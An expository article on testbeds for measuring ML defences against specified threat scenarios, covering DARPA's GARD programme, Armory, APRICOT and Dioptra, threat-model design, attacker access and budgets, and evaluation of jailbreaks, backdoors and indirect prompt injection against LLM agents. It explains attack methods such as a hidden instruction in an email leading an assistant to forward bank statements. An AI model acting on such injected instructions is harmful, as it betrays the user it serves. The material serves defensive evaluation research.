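# Testbeds for measuring how well machine-learning systems can be defended against named threat scenarios

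## What a threat-scenario testbed is and where the idea came from

A threat-scenario testbed is a collection of software, data, attacks, baseline defences and scoring rules that lets researchers test different defences for a machine-learning (ML) system under the same conditions. Each test is based on a threat scenario, a written statement of the system under attack, the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget, and the outcome that counts as success. The tester runs the system against an attacker who fits the statement, with and without a defence, and scores the results. The phrase goes back to a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In its announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA promised a testbed "for characterizing ML defensibility relative to threat scenarios". DARPA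 had image, sound and video recognition in mind. Researchers now face the same task with chatbots and with agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a mailbox to carry out a user's request.

### No robustness without a named attacker

Whether a model is robust, or a defence works, depends on the attacker, so a test has to specify one. Armory's *Scenarios*, the documentation of the testbed that DARPA's programme produced, gives the example of an image classifier that sorts overhead photographs into 45 kinds of scene with 93% accuracy. One attacker adds the same faint pattern to every photograph, and accuracy falls to 6%. Another pastes a patch over as much as a quarter of each photograph, and accuracy falls to 23%. If the defender compresses each photograph as a JPEG before classification, which blurs fine detail, accuracy rises to 40% under the faint pattern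 but falls to 21% under the patch. The 40% probably overstates how well the defence works, since the testers computed both attacks on the undefended model and reused them on the defended one.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, as part of the defence itself, because a scientific claim must be open to refutation. An attacker without limits can always win, by altering the model's weights or by changing a picture so much that it shows something else, so an unqualified claim of robustness is false. And if the people making the claim can dismiss each successful attack afterwards as unfair, no experiment can refute it.

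A security test also measures a different quantity from an accuracy benchmark. The benchmark reports an average over fixed inputs, while the security test concerns the worst input that an opponent can find. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with true label $y$, and a loss $L$ that measures the error, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big],$$

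where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the attacker has moved the input from $x$ to $x'$, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget.

Random testing is bad at finding that maximum. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an opponent who has found it can trigger it at will. DARPA excluded general robustness to noise from its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), for the same reason, since an attacker can reliably produce inputs that are too improbable to matter under random noise. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), heavy random simulated snow barely affected image classifiers, while lighter snow with flakes optimised against the model caused confident errors.

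The worst case is also much harder to measure. A few hundred samples give a decent estimate of an average, but for realistic systems nobody can usually compute the maximum exactly, so testers use the best available attack instead. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes the common evaluation procedures as a "tractable surrogate" for the true risk. This substitute can only underestimate the risk, so a weak attack makes the defence look better than it is. Failed attacks can support a claim of robustness but not prove it, because one successful attack within the rules would refute it.

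### Kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. DARPA's announcement cites a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a human driver would have recognized it easily.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's weights. For example, a spammer might feed a mail filter misleading messages so that it learns to let junk through. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off; without the trigger, the model works normally. In one of Armory's scenarios, the operator of a traffic-sign classifier keeps retraining it on pictures from outside suppliers. The attacker puts a small mark on some pictures of one sign, labels them as another sign, and can later cause a misreading just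 by showing the mark. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025), backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

Language models brought two more threat scenarios, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, such as someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison even though its developer forbids it. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, someone asks an agent to summarise a mailbox, and the agent follows a stranger's instruction in one of the messages to forward the bank statements. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) distinguish the two by aim in *The Attacker Moves Second*: a jailbreak elicits harmful knowledge, and an injection remotely triggers a malicious action.

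### What the attacker can see, and who moves last

DARPA's call distinguished three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the full model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe the outputs. A blind attacker can't query the model at all, and typically prepares the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will transfer. NIST adds a grey area between white and black, where the attacker might know a model's architecture but not its weights.

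Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. This follows a principle that cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, that a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but should expect the method to leak. A system that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the converse is not true. This inference is less reliable in practice, because many white-box attacks follow the model's gradients, the directions in which small changes to the input raise its error, and some defences merely scramble the gradients. Gradient-based attacks then fail where simply querying the model would have succeeded.

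Attacks also differ in when the tester designs them. A static attack is fixed before the tester knows the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence within the limits of the threat model. If the defender then repairs the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the tester has to start again.

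Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares them on tool-using agents, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. Averaged over the defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that reach their goal) was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences with the best static results let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. The adaptive attackers had only black-box access and revised each attempt after seeing the result of the last. An adaptive attack therefore need not be white-box, although NIST lists adaptive attacks under the white-box heading, and readers of test results have to check for both. Nasr and colleagues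 report that developers of defences against jailbreaks and injections still usually test them on fixed attack strings, or with weak optimisers that weren't designed to attack the defence being tested.

### DARPA's GARD programme

By February 2019, when DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), researchers had published dozens of attacks on image classifiers and defences against them, and new attacks kept overtaking the defences. DARPA said that the defences worked only against particular attacks. Even the most promising, adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, protected only against changes that were small by one predetermined measure. An attacker who changed the image in some other way still got through. DARPA also said that evaluations relied on "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security".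 Much of the work used datasets too simple for anyone to draw conclusions about large systems, and most of it altered digital images directly, whereas a real attacker might have to alter a physical object, for example by putting a sticker on a street sign.

GARD therefore had three objectives: to develop a theoretical foundation for defensible AI, to create general defence algorithms instead of attack-specific ones, and to build a scenario-based evaluation framework to find which defence works best in a particular situation "given available resources". DARPA planned 48 months of work. One team would build the testbed, several others would develop theories and defences, and a government evaluator would devise scenarios that varied in what the attacker knew and could access.

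In December 2021 the agency released the results to the public. DARPA (2021) credits four resources to Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Armory, the testbed itself, is software that runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios and lets the user vary them. It takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that began outside GARD and that the programme extended.

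The third resource, APRICOT, is a set of photographs of real scenes containing printed patches that make an object detector report things that are not there. *APRICOT* (2019) describes patches crafted against three detection models and ten classes of object. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which tests a defence on the set, reports 1,011 photographs of sixty patches. Six patches are for development and the other fifty-four for testing, so a defence must handle patches its developer did not tune it on.

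The fourth is Google's self-study material, which consists of "test dummies", defences that represent common ideas and are known to fail. Researchers can use them to practise finding the fault. Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, compared the release with cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a scheme has improved the technology.

GARD wound down in fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and a DARPA official, Matt Turek, said that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences. Armory's public scenario sheets neither support nor contradict that claim, since the defences they report are baselines such as JPEG compression. DARPA later launched SABER, a programme to send red teams (people who play the adversary) against autonomous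 ground and air systems in battlefield settings. At the launch, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) conceded that most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratories, with complete access to the model, and did not necessarily show how well the attacks would work in the field.

### Defensibility and measured robustness

"Defensibility" in DARPA's phrase means how well anyone could protect a system in a given scenario with the resources the defender has, whereas robustness is measured on one system with one defence. A poor score may mean that the defence is poor or that no defence could have done much better in that scenario, and a tester cannot tell which from the score alone. For this reason, DARPA expected its own measure of a defence's success to vary with the scenario, and added a comparison with a known baseline defence.

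For simple scenarios, theorists can calculate part of the answer. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives a minimum error rate for any classifier under attack. If an attacker can move any image by a distance of at most $\beta$, and a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 lie within $2\beta$ of each other, the attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them. No classifier can label that picture correctly for both. The bound comes from matching as many such pairs as possible, using each image once. With $k$ images of each digit and $m$ matched pairs, every classifier must get at least $m$ of the $2k$ images wrong under attack, an error rate of $m/2k$. For example, if 200 pairs can be matched among 2,000 threes and 2,000 sevens, the minimum error rate is 5%.

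Judged by that floor, CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, should be easier to defend than the handwritten digits of MNIST, because an attacker needs a much larger budget to reduce every classifier to guessing. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a budget of 1.5 on the photographs, against 3.8 on the digits. The weakness lay in the models and the training method, but a robustness score alone would have suggested that the photographs were inherently harder to defend. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extend the calculation to more than two classes and find a far wider gap between trained models and the optimum.

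These bounds can overstate what a defender can achieve, because they allow any classifier, including ones that nobody knows how to train or that would take too much computing power to run. DARPA's notion of defensibility takes the defender's computing power and time into account. The bounds also require a precise description of everything the attacker can do to an input, which is possible for a limit on pixel changes but not for "any text a stranger might put in an email". Evidence about the defensibility of language models and agents therefore comes mostly from running defences and measuring how well the best one performs.

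### The parts of a testbed

Any such test needs six things. Armory's overhead-image case has all of them:

| Part | What it settles | In the overhead-image case |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Who attacks what, with which aims and limits | An attacker wants to evade a real-time scene classifier or divert attention to dull scenes; a human watches passively at most |
| Environment | The system and data on which the test runs | A trained classifier and 45 classes of 700 images each |
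| Attacker | The procedure that looks for successful attacks | A faint pattern or a patch that works across many images, with black-box, white-box and adaptive versions |
| Judge | Whether an attack succeeded | A comparison of the classifier's label with the true one, or with the attacker's target |
| Score | How the outcomes become numbers | Accuracy with and without attack, size of the change, computing cost to both sides |
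| Baseline | What a new defence has to beat | The undefended model, and the same model with JPEG compression |

A dataset of attacks provides only some of the parts of a testbed. *APRICOT* was released in the hope that it would serve as a testbed for object-detection defences, and Armory supplies much of what the photographs lack by adding a detector to run on them, a baseline defence and a scoring rule. Armory cannot make the attacker adaptive, because the patches were printed before the defender chose a defence.

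## Writing down the threat scenario

The scenario comes first because the rest of the testbed depends on it. If its author leaves something out, each tester has to make up the missing part, and two careful testers can then get opposite results for the same defence. A complete scenario specifies the system and its task, the attacker's goal, the point of entry, the access level, the attacker's knowledge of the defence, the attack budget, the defender's own limits and the success criterion.

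### What a scenario has to settle

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, stress that a deployed model is usually one component of a larger system. Their conference presentation of the work (2023) used Facebook's spam filter as an example. The filter's early layers are meant to stop bulk attacks, such as thousands of probing queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model behind them. Two testers could therefore both say they had tested Facebook's spam detector, yet get different results. One who sends queries straight to the model may find it easy to fool, while one who attacks the whole filter may never reach the model.

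Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call an attack targeted if it must cause a particular error, such as labelling a cat as a dog, and untargeted if any error will do. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a tester can make a defence look stronger by counting only targeted successes. Armory's speech-recognition scenario adds a subtler goal, a transcript that contradicts the speaker but differs from the original in few words. If the attacker removes one "not" from a twenty-word sentence, the word error rate is only 5%, even though the attack has completely succeeded in changing the meaning.

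The point of entry covers both where the attacker can interfere and what the attacker may do there. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom. At the strictest level, the attacker is given an input and may change it only in ways that nobody can notice. The next three allow any change that preserves the content, any input that looks innocent, and any input that carries a required payload, such as working malware. The last allows any input at all. They tested the effect of this freedom on the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, which had survived many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. When the attacker could rewrite the background of the picture while leaving the digit legible, the defence failed every time. A single line drawn across the picture at random fooled the model after a median of six queries.

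For agents, the threat scenario specifies what a stranger can write and where. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), the attacker can insert text at set places in a document, message or tool result, but cannot edit, delete or reorder what is already there. *AgentSecBench* (2026) also puts the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the defence's code and the scoring code out of the attacker's reach. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises earlier work for letting the attacker change the agent's surroundings at will, which few real attackers can do. For classifiers, *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested twelve attacks that entered phishing-website detectors at different stages of processing. The realistic attacks lowered detection by 3 to 10%, and the most realistic had no significant effect on some detectors.

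Testers use the same words for different levels of access. In DARPA's call, a black-box attacker can query the model, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues report that most of the literature uses the term for an attacker who knows nothing. Attackers who can query the model also differ greatly in what they see. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022), a framework that stages attacks and defences as a game, separates a "soft" black box, which returns the model's probabilities, from a "hard" one, which returns only its chosen label. If a change lowers the probability of the right answer from 99% to 95%, an attacker who sees probabilities knows that it helped, while one who sees only labels can't tell until the label flips.

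An attacker's access to the model is also separate from its knowledge of the particular case. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) treats these separately. Its attacker may or may not have the model's weights, and may or may not know what the user will ask and what the mailbox contains. An attacker who doesn't know the request and the mailbox contents has to write one injection that works across many tasks. The attack generator in *On Task, Off Track* has no access to the model's internals, which makes the test black-box. But it receives the user's request, an accepted answer and the testers' criteria for checking the result, so the term "black-box" alone would suggest a much less informed attacker.

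A scenario also has to specify whether the attacker knows the defence, or equivalently who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defence produces a fixed stream of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. The detector will therefore work in a test that fixes the attack first, but it may fail if the attacker can study it. Several published detectors failed this way, and the papers often hadn't made clear which kind of protection was being claimed. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented the cycle of claims and refutations. At the extreme, *SecInfer* (2025) assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence's algorithms and the weights of the models involved.

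An attacker's budget needs a unit as well as a size. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method got 392 tries at each request and the other got one. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 works is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. *AutoPI* (2026) instead gives competing attackers equal computing power. People's time may matter more than either tries or computing power. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 but submitted first. Which team used less of its budget depends on whether the budget is measured in queries or hours.

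The defender has limits too, which authors often forget. A defence that runs the model ten times on every message and takes a vote may win a test with no time limit but be too slow for a live service. DARPA therefore asked how much computing power each defence needs, and warned that a defence could reach its accuracy goal and still need too much to be practical. The defender may also have limited access to the model. *AttriGuard* (2026) assumes an administrator who manages how the agent runs but cannot inspect the model's internal activity, which rules out any defence that reads it.

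Finally, the testers have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. *SecInfer* counts an attack as successful if the model's response means roughly what the attacker wanted it to say. Hofer and colleagues check the state of the mailbox afterwards. If an agent says it will forward a file to the attacker but mistypes the address, the attack succeeds by *SecInfer*'s criterion and fails by theirs. In *AgentSecBench*, an attack succeeds if the model reveals a protected string, emits a forbidden word or selects a forbidden action.

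### GARD's factors and phases

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals listed eleven factors that GARD's scenarios would combine in different ways. Several concern the attacker: whether the attack comes during training or use, how much the attacker knows about the model, its training data and its role, and whether the attacker alters a digital file or the physical scene in front of the camera. Others concern the defender, who might detect attacks and cut off further input, or adapt to the attacks. Both sides would have limits on time and computing power. The remaining factors extend the scenarios to sound and video, to tasks such as locating objects or predicting events, to learning methods other than deep networks, and to several attacks at once.

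DARPA's reasons for including two of these factors show that a single field can determine whether a defence works. Hiding the model does nothing to stop a blind attacker, who doesn't need to see it, and a defence that protects only images already in the system won't stop an attacker who puts a sticker on a street sign.

The list doesn't include the attacker's goal or what counts as success. For each scenario, the government evaluator would define these by writing a specific threat model, with constraints on attack and defence, and deciding which costs and errors mattered most.

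The scenarios would become harder over three phases. Phase 1 would last twelve months and use a single sensor, such as one camera. Phase 2 would last eighteen months and add multiple sensors, combined attacks, backdoors, and attackers who had more resources and could query the model. Phase 3, also eighteen months, would mix kinds of sensor, such as sound with video, and let defences respond during an attack, while attackers would get the model's weights and still more resources. Each phase would include at least one scenario in the physical world. Defences in phase 1 would have to restore more than 30% of the accuracy lost to an attack, rising to more than 95% in phase 3.

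Starting with weak attackers lets a team find out early whether an idea works at all. But the plan left white-box attackers until last, so a defence that relied on attackers not knowing the system could pass for two and a half years before anyone noticed the weakness.

### Reading an Armory scenario card

Armory has a short card for each of its scenarios. The card for multi-object tracking, last updated in October 2022, describes a system that follows several pedestrians through video of a city street. The videos come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and each frame contains a green screen where the attacker's patch can appear.

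The card defines the system well, because it specifies the dataset and supplies a trained tracker, so all testers can start from the same model. The attacker aims to degrade the tracker's performance by inserting patches. The attack is "physical-like", meaning that the testers add the patch digitally but use data about the lighting to make it look like a printed object in the scene. The green screen determines the patch's size and shape.

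The most informative line requires the patch to have the same texture in every frame. The attacker therefore has to find one pattern that works from all the angles and distances in the video, like a poster on a wall. Without this rule, the attacker could compute a new pattern for each frame, as if the patch were a video screen. The rule probably makes the attack harder, and it matches the physical attack the scenario represents.

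The card also specifies the scoring. Detection accuracy measures whether the tracker finds the pedestrians, and association accuracy measures whether it keeps following the same person. The overall score, HOTA, is the geometric mean of the two, averaged over several thresholds for how precisely the tracker must locate each person. The baseline defence compresses the frames as JPEGs, and there are two baseline attacks.

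However, the card has no entry for the access level. Armory's cards for image and speaker classification list black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks, but here the tester has to guess. One baseline attack relies on a differentiable model of how the patch appears in the scene, which suggests that the attacker can use gradients, but this doesn't set a rule for other attacks. The card also doesn't specify whether the attacker knows about the JPEG compression, how many rounds of optimisation the attacker gets, or how much delay a defence may add. "Non-real time" could mean that the attacker, the defender or both don't have to work at the speed of the video.

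The card leaves the attacker's goal open too. Suppose one attack hides pedestrians, leaving detection at 0.25 and association at 0.64, while another makes the tracker confuse people, leaving detection at 0.64 and association at 0.25. At a single standard of precision, both give a score of $\sqrt{0.25\times0.64}=0.4$, so the attacks count as equally successful. For a car that has to brake, however, missing a pedestrian is much worse than swapping the identities of two. The card also sets no threshold below which the tracker has failed.

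Anyone who runs Armory's configuration files unchanged will use the same settings and so get comparable results. The gaps in the card matter when someone tests a new attack or defence and must rely on the card alone to judge what is fair.

### The scenario as a probability

For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues give the scenario a formal definition. A probabilistic threat model is a triple

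$$\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C}).$$

The success criterion $s(R;P)$ equals 1 if the response $R$ to a harmful request $P$ is undesirable behaviour, and 0 otherwise. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ specifies the requests of interest and the weight of each kind. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover everything else that governs the attack, such as the constraints on the attacker and the resources and information available.

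Once someone has specified all three, the attack success rate becomes an estimate of a definite quantity. Suppose the attacker rewrites the request as $\tau(P)$ and gets one response from the system $L$. The quantity is then

$$\alpha_1=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(\tau(P));P)=1\big].$$

If the attacker has $K$ tries and needs only one success, it is

$$\alpha_K=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k\le K}\, s(L(\tau_k(P));P)=1\Big].$$

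Chouldechova and colleagues call this last choice "aggregation." Success rates that are aggregated differently estimate different quantities, so comparing them gives little evidence about which system is safer.

The distribution of requests can matter just as much. If 80% of attempts to extract insults from a chatbot succeed, but only 10% of attempts to extract poison recipes do, a test with equal numbers of each gives an overall success rate of 45%. A test in which only one request in ten is for insults gives 17%, even though the chatbot, the attacker and the criterion are the same.

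The definition also separates what testers want to know from what they can observe. In practice, testers don't have the ideal criterion $s$, so they use a judge $J$ (a person, a rule or another model) in its place, and a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$. If a scenario defines success only as a yes from the judge, testers have no way to say that the judge made a mistake.

The definition has weaknesses as a guide to writing scenarios. $\mathcal{C}$ is a catch-all, so an author can write down all three parts and still forget the access level. The probability is an average over goals, but an attacker who doesn't care which goal succeeds will choose the easiest. A system could have a low $\alpha_1$ and still fail every time on one rare kind of request, so for such attackers the tester needs a separate result for each kind of goal. Extending the definition to agents would mean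 replacing $P$ with the user's request, the contents of the mailbox and the attacker's aim, and $R$ with the state of the mailbox afterwards.

### Completing a scenario for an email assistant

"An attacker hijacks an email assistant" specifies little beyond the kind of system. The second column below fills in the rest of the scenario, separating model access from knowledge of the case as Hofer and colleagues do. The third column changes one field at a time, and the fourth lists what the tester can still learn from a result for the original scenario after each change.

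| Field | Complete scenario | Change | Does the original result still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and task | A fixed version of an assistant that can read, send and delete mail without asking; the user wants a summary of today's messages | The assistant asks the user before it sends anything | No: the attacker now has to get past a person as well |
| Goal | Send the latest bank statement to the attacker | Delete a message | No: a check on recipients won't stop a deletion |
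| Point of entry | The text of one incoming email | A calendar invitation | No: a filter on incoming mail never sees it |
| Access level | Queries to the same assistant on the attacker's own account | The model's weights as well | A successful attack still works; a failed one proves nothing |
| Knowledge | The tools and the defence, but not the user's request or other mail | The user's request as well | As for access |
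| Budget | 100 rehearsals, then one email to the victim | 100 rehearsals, then ten emails | As for access |
| Defender's limits | One extra model call per message and no retraining | Retraining allowed | Yes for the old defence, but a better one may now be available |
| Success criterion | The outbox shows the statement going to the attacker | The assistant tries to send it, even if something blocks it | Successes still count, but some failures become successes |

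Changing the bank's name or the day the message arrives gives the tester another case of the same scenario, as long as the scenario's author meant it to cover such cases.

Changing the system, the attacker's goal or the point of entry creates a different test, so a defence can pass either one and fail the other. Giving the attacker more access, knowledge or attempts makes the same test harder. A defence that passes the harder version should also pass the original, and it may pass the original even if it fails the harder version. The looser success criterion, which counts any attempt by the assistant to send the statement, also makes the test harder, because the assistant cannot send the statement without attempting to.

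Changing the attacker affects the scenario most. If the user wants the assistant to misbehave, the scenario becomes a jailbreak, and a defence that protects the user's instructions from strangers would protect the attacker's instructions.

### Realistic attackers and worst-case attackers

Researchers disagree about which attacker to write into these fields. Many follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that designers should expect their method to leak, and assume an attacker who knows the whole system and has ample resources. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A scenario modelled on current criminals may be out of date next year, and a tester who assumes full knowledge doesn't have to predict what attackers will learn.

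Ahmed and colleagues reply that only an insider could have such knowledge, while most organisations worry about outsiders. A company can keep white-box attackers out by protecting its model files, which also improves the security of everything else it runs. They cite a survey in which practitioners found attacks on machine learning "futuristic", and they blame this partly on the threat model. Even so, the first experiment with *Ares* used a white-box attacker. The defender answered each query with a model chosen at random from a pool of up to six, and the attacker had twenty steps to cause an error. The attacker generally won, and adversarial training delayed this only slightly. The experiment provides no evidence about how the defence would do against outsiders, whom the paper considers more important.

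Apruzzese and colleagues argue on economic grounds that a defence should aim to raise the attacker's costs, since anyone with enough resources can break any system. They expect a real attacker to choose the cheapest method that works. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, they found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the few they examined more closely used decades-old tricks.

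This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. Victims don't report attacks they never notice. The phishing pages were ones for which the detector's result was uncertain, so they wouldn't have included a page that fooled it completely. When discussing whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues concede on a slide near the end of their presentation, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

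People who favor worst-case testing can also argue that gradients are convenient for an attacker but not necessary. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, which follows the same strategy as a gradient attack without needing the model's weights. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, a query-only attack even succeeded more often than a gradient-based one against one small model. A white-box test may therefore approximate what a patient attacker could do without inside access.

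That argument holds only if an attacker can at least query the system and see the results. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot query software that watches a network for intruders, and that they cannot freely alter the features it measures because those features depend on one another. The paper considers defences against gradient attacks a poor use of money in this field. Whether the worst case is worth testing may depend on whether the system gives outsiders any feedback.

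Gilmer and colleagues instead complain that the supposed worst case is often too weak. By their count, well over fifty papers on defences gave the attacker a random image and allowed only a small change to it. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found none. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Malware authors can write whatever program they like. These attackers know less than a white-box attacker but can do far more, so a defence may survive the standard test and fail against someone with no technical skill. A scenario can therefore overstate what the attacker knows and understate what the attacker can do, so making it more realistic doesn't necessarily make the attacker weaker.

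The paper also describes an attacker who submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they increase the model's errors on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them, and he would choose a defence by estimating how often an attacker is present. One defended image classifier in the paper would do better overall than the undefended model only if attackers of the specified kind were behind more than 7.1% of the inputs.

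With language models, the disagreement has shifted towards what the attacker knows of the user's task and how often the attacker may try. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found only nine works that assumed white-box access and describes a general move towards more practical attacks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* restricts the attacker to web pages, inbox messages and other places that a stranger could reach. *AutoPI* uses the same kind of entry point but tells the attacker the user's exact task and allows many attempts. It calls this setup "deliberately permissive" and justifies it on the grounds that many models already resist most fixed attacks, so the open question is whether any injection can break them. The two papers could report very different success rates for the same agent without contradicting each other.

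Testing against both attackers shows how well a defence works now and how much protection would remain if attackers learned the method. *AttriGuard* tests its defence against a "realistic" attacker with no knowledge of the system and an "adaptive" one with complete knowledge, though it acknowledges that the second is unlikely to exist. Suppose a defence lets through 2% of the uninformed attacker's attempts and 60% of the informed one's. It may well be worth installing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are valuable because such attackers are more common. But the owner should expect the protection to fade as the method becomes known, and should keep the assistant away from anything too valuable to lose.

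Testing a defence against both an informed and an uninformed attacker can also expose a faulty test. The informed attacker can always copy the uninformed one, so it should do at least as well. If the defence appears to hold better against the informed attacker, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, the tester's attack for the informed case has probably got stuck.

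## Building the test environment

Before anyone can test a defence in a written scenario, an engineer has to turn the scenario into running software. Anyone who repeats a run should get the same result, and that result should depend on the attack and the defence, not on accidents of the set-up. Standard tools make runs repeatable, but accidents of the set-up are harder to rule out, and in published benchmarks they have made some systems look weaker than they were and others look stronger.

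### Configuration files, containers and interchangeable parts

In Armory, the tester describes each run in a configuration file, including the model, dataset, attack and defence. A single command then starts a Docker container, runs the test, writes the results to a folder and removes the container. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so it runs the same way on a laptop as on a rented server. Anyone with the configuration file can repeat the test without guessing at settings or software versions.

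Each attack also has to work with each defence. Armory's developers write each one as a subclass of a standard type in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the rest of the software can call any attack or defence in the same way. Ten attacks and eight defences therefore require 18 pieces of connecting code, one for each, rather than the 80 that could be needed to connect every pair separately. A new defence can run against all ten attacks immediately.

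A common interface works best for the attacks its designers had in mind. Armory's poisoning scenarios normally report four measures, some of which assume that the attacker also tampers with the test images. The Witches' Brew attack alters only the training data, so that the model misclassifies a few images chosen in advance. According to Armory's *Witches' Brew Poisoning*, the four usual measures make no sense for this attack, so the developers replaced them with three others.

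Computing the poisoned data for Witches' Brew takes a long time, so Armory saves it and reuses it unless the tester asks for a fresh set. Reusing the data makes comparisons fairer, because every defence is tested against the same poisoned data, but it also makes the attack static.

NIST also built its testbed, Dioptra, around interchangeable parts. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, a user submits an experiment to a queue through a web page or a Python program. A worker, which is a Docker container with the necessary libraries, then runs the experiment. A central store keeps the datasets, models and results.

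Dioptra's users build an experiment from plugins, which are collections of Python functions for steps such as loading images or running an attack. A task graph connects the steps. According to NIST's *Dioptra Components*, every input and output has a type, which lets the software catch mismatches, such as a list of scores passed to a function that needs a trained model.

Armory's scenario classes fix the order of the steps for each threat scenario, whereas Dioptra's users arrange the steps themselves. Dioptra is therefore better suited to experiments that its designers didn't plan for, but it leaves more of the threat scenario up to the user. For example, a user who means to run an adaptive attack might compute the attack on the undefended model and then apply the defence to the finished images. A type check would presumably miss this mistake, because each step's output is still a valid input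 to the next.

### Physical attacks rendered in software

Physical attacks are hard to make both repeatable and adaptive, because for each new defence the tester would have to design and print a new patch, then photograph it from every angle. Dynamic APRICOT, a successor to the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, avoids this by using green screens and lighting data, as Armory's pedestrian-tracking scenario does. According to Armory, Dynamic APRICOT has more than 1,000 images of 15 scenes, taken with three shapes of screen and from three distances, three heights and three camera angles.

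The attacker tries to make an object detector classify a patch as an everyday object. The tester computes the patch against the chosen model and defence, and software renders it into the scene, so the patch can change with every defence while the scene, camera and weather stay the same.

Another Armory scenario uses rendered patches on images from the CARLA simulator. The detector receives both a colour image and a depth image, which records how far away everything is, and the attacker alters both. It isn't obvious what physical object this represents, since a printed poster changes the colours a camera sees but hardly changes the distances.

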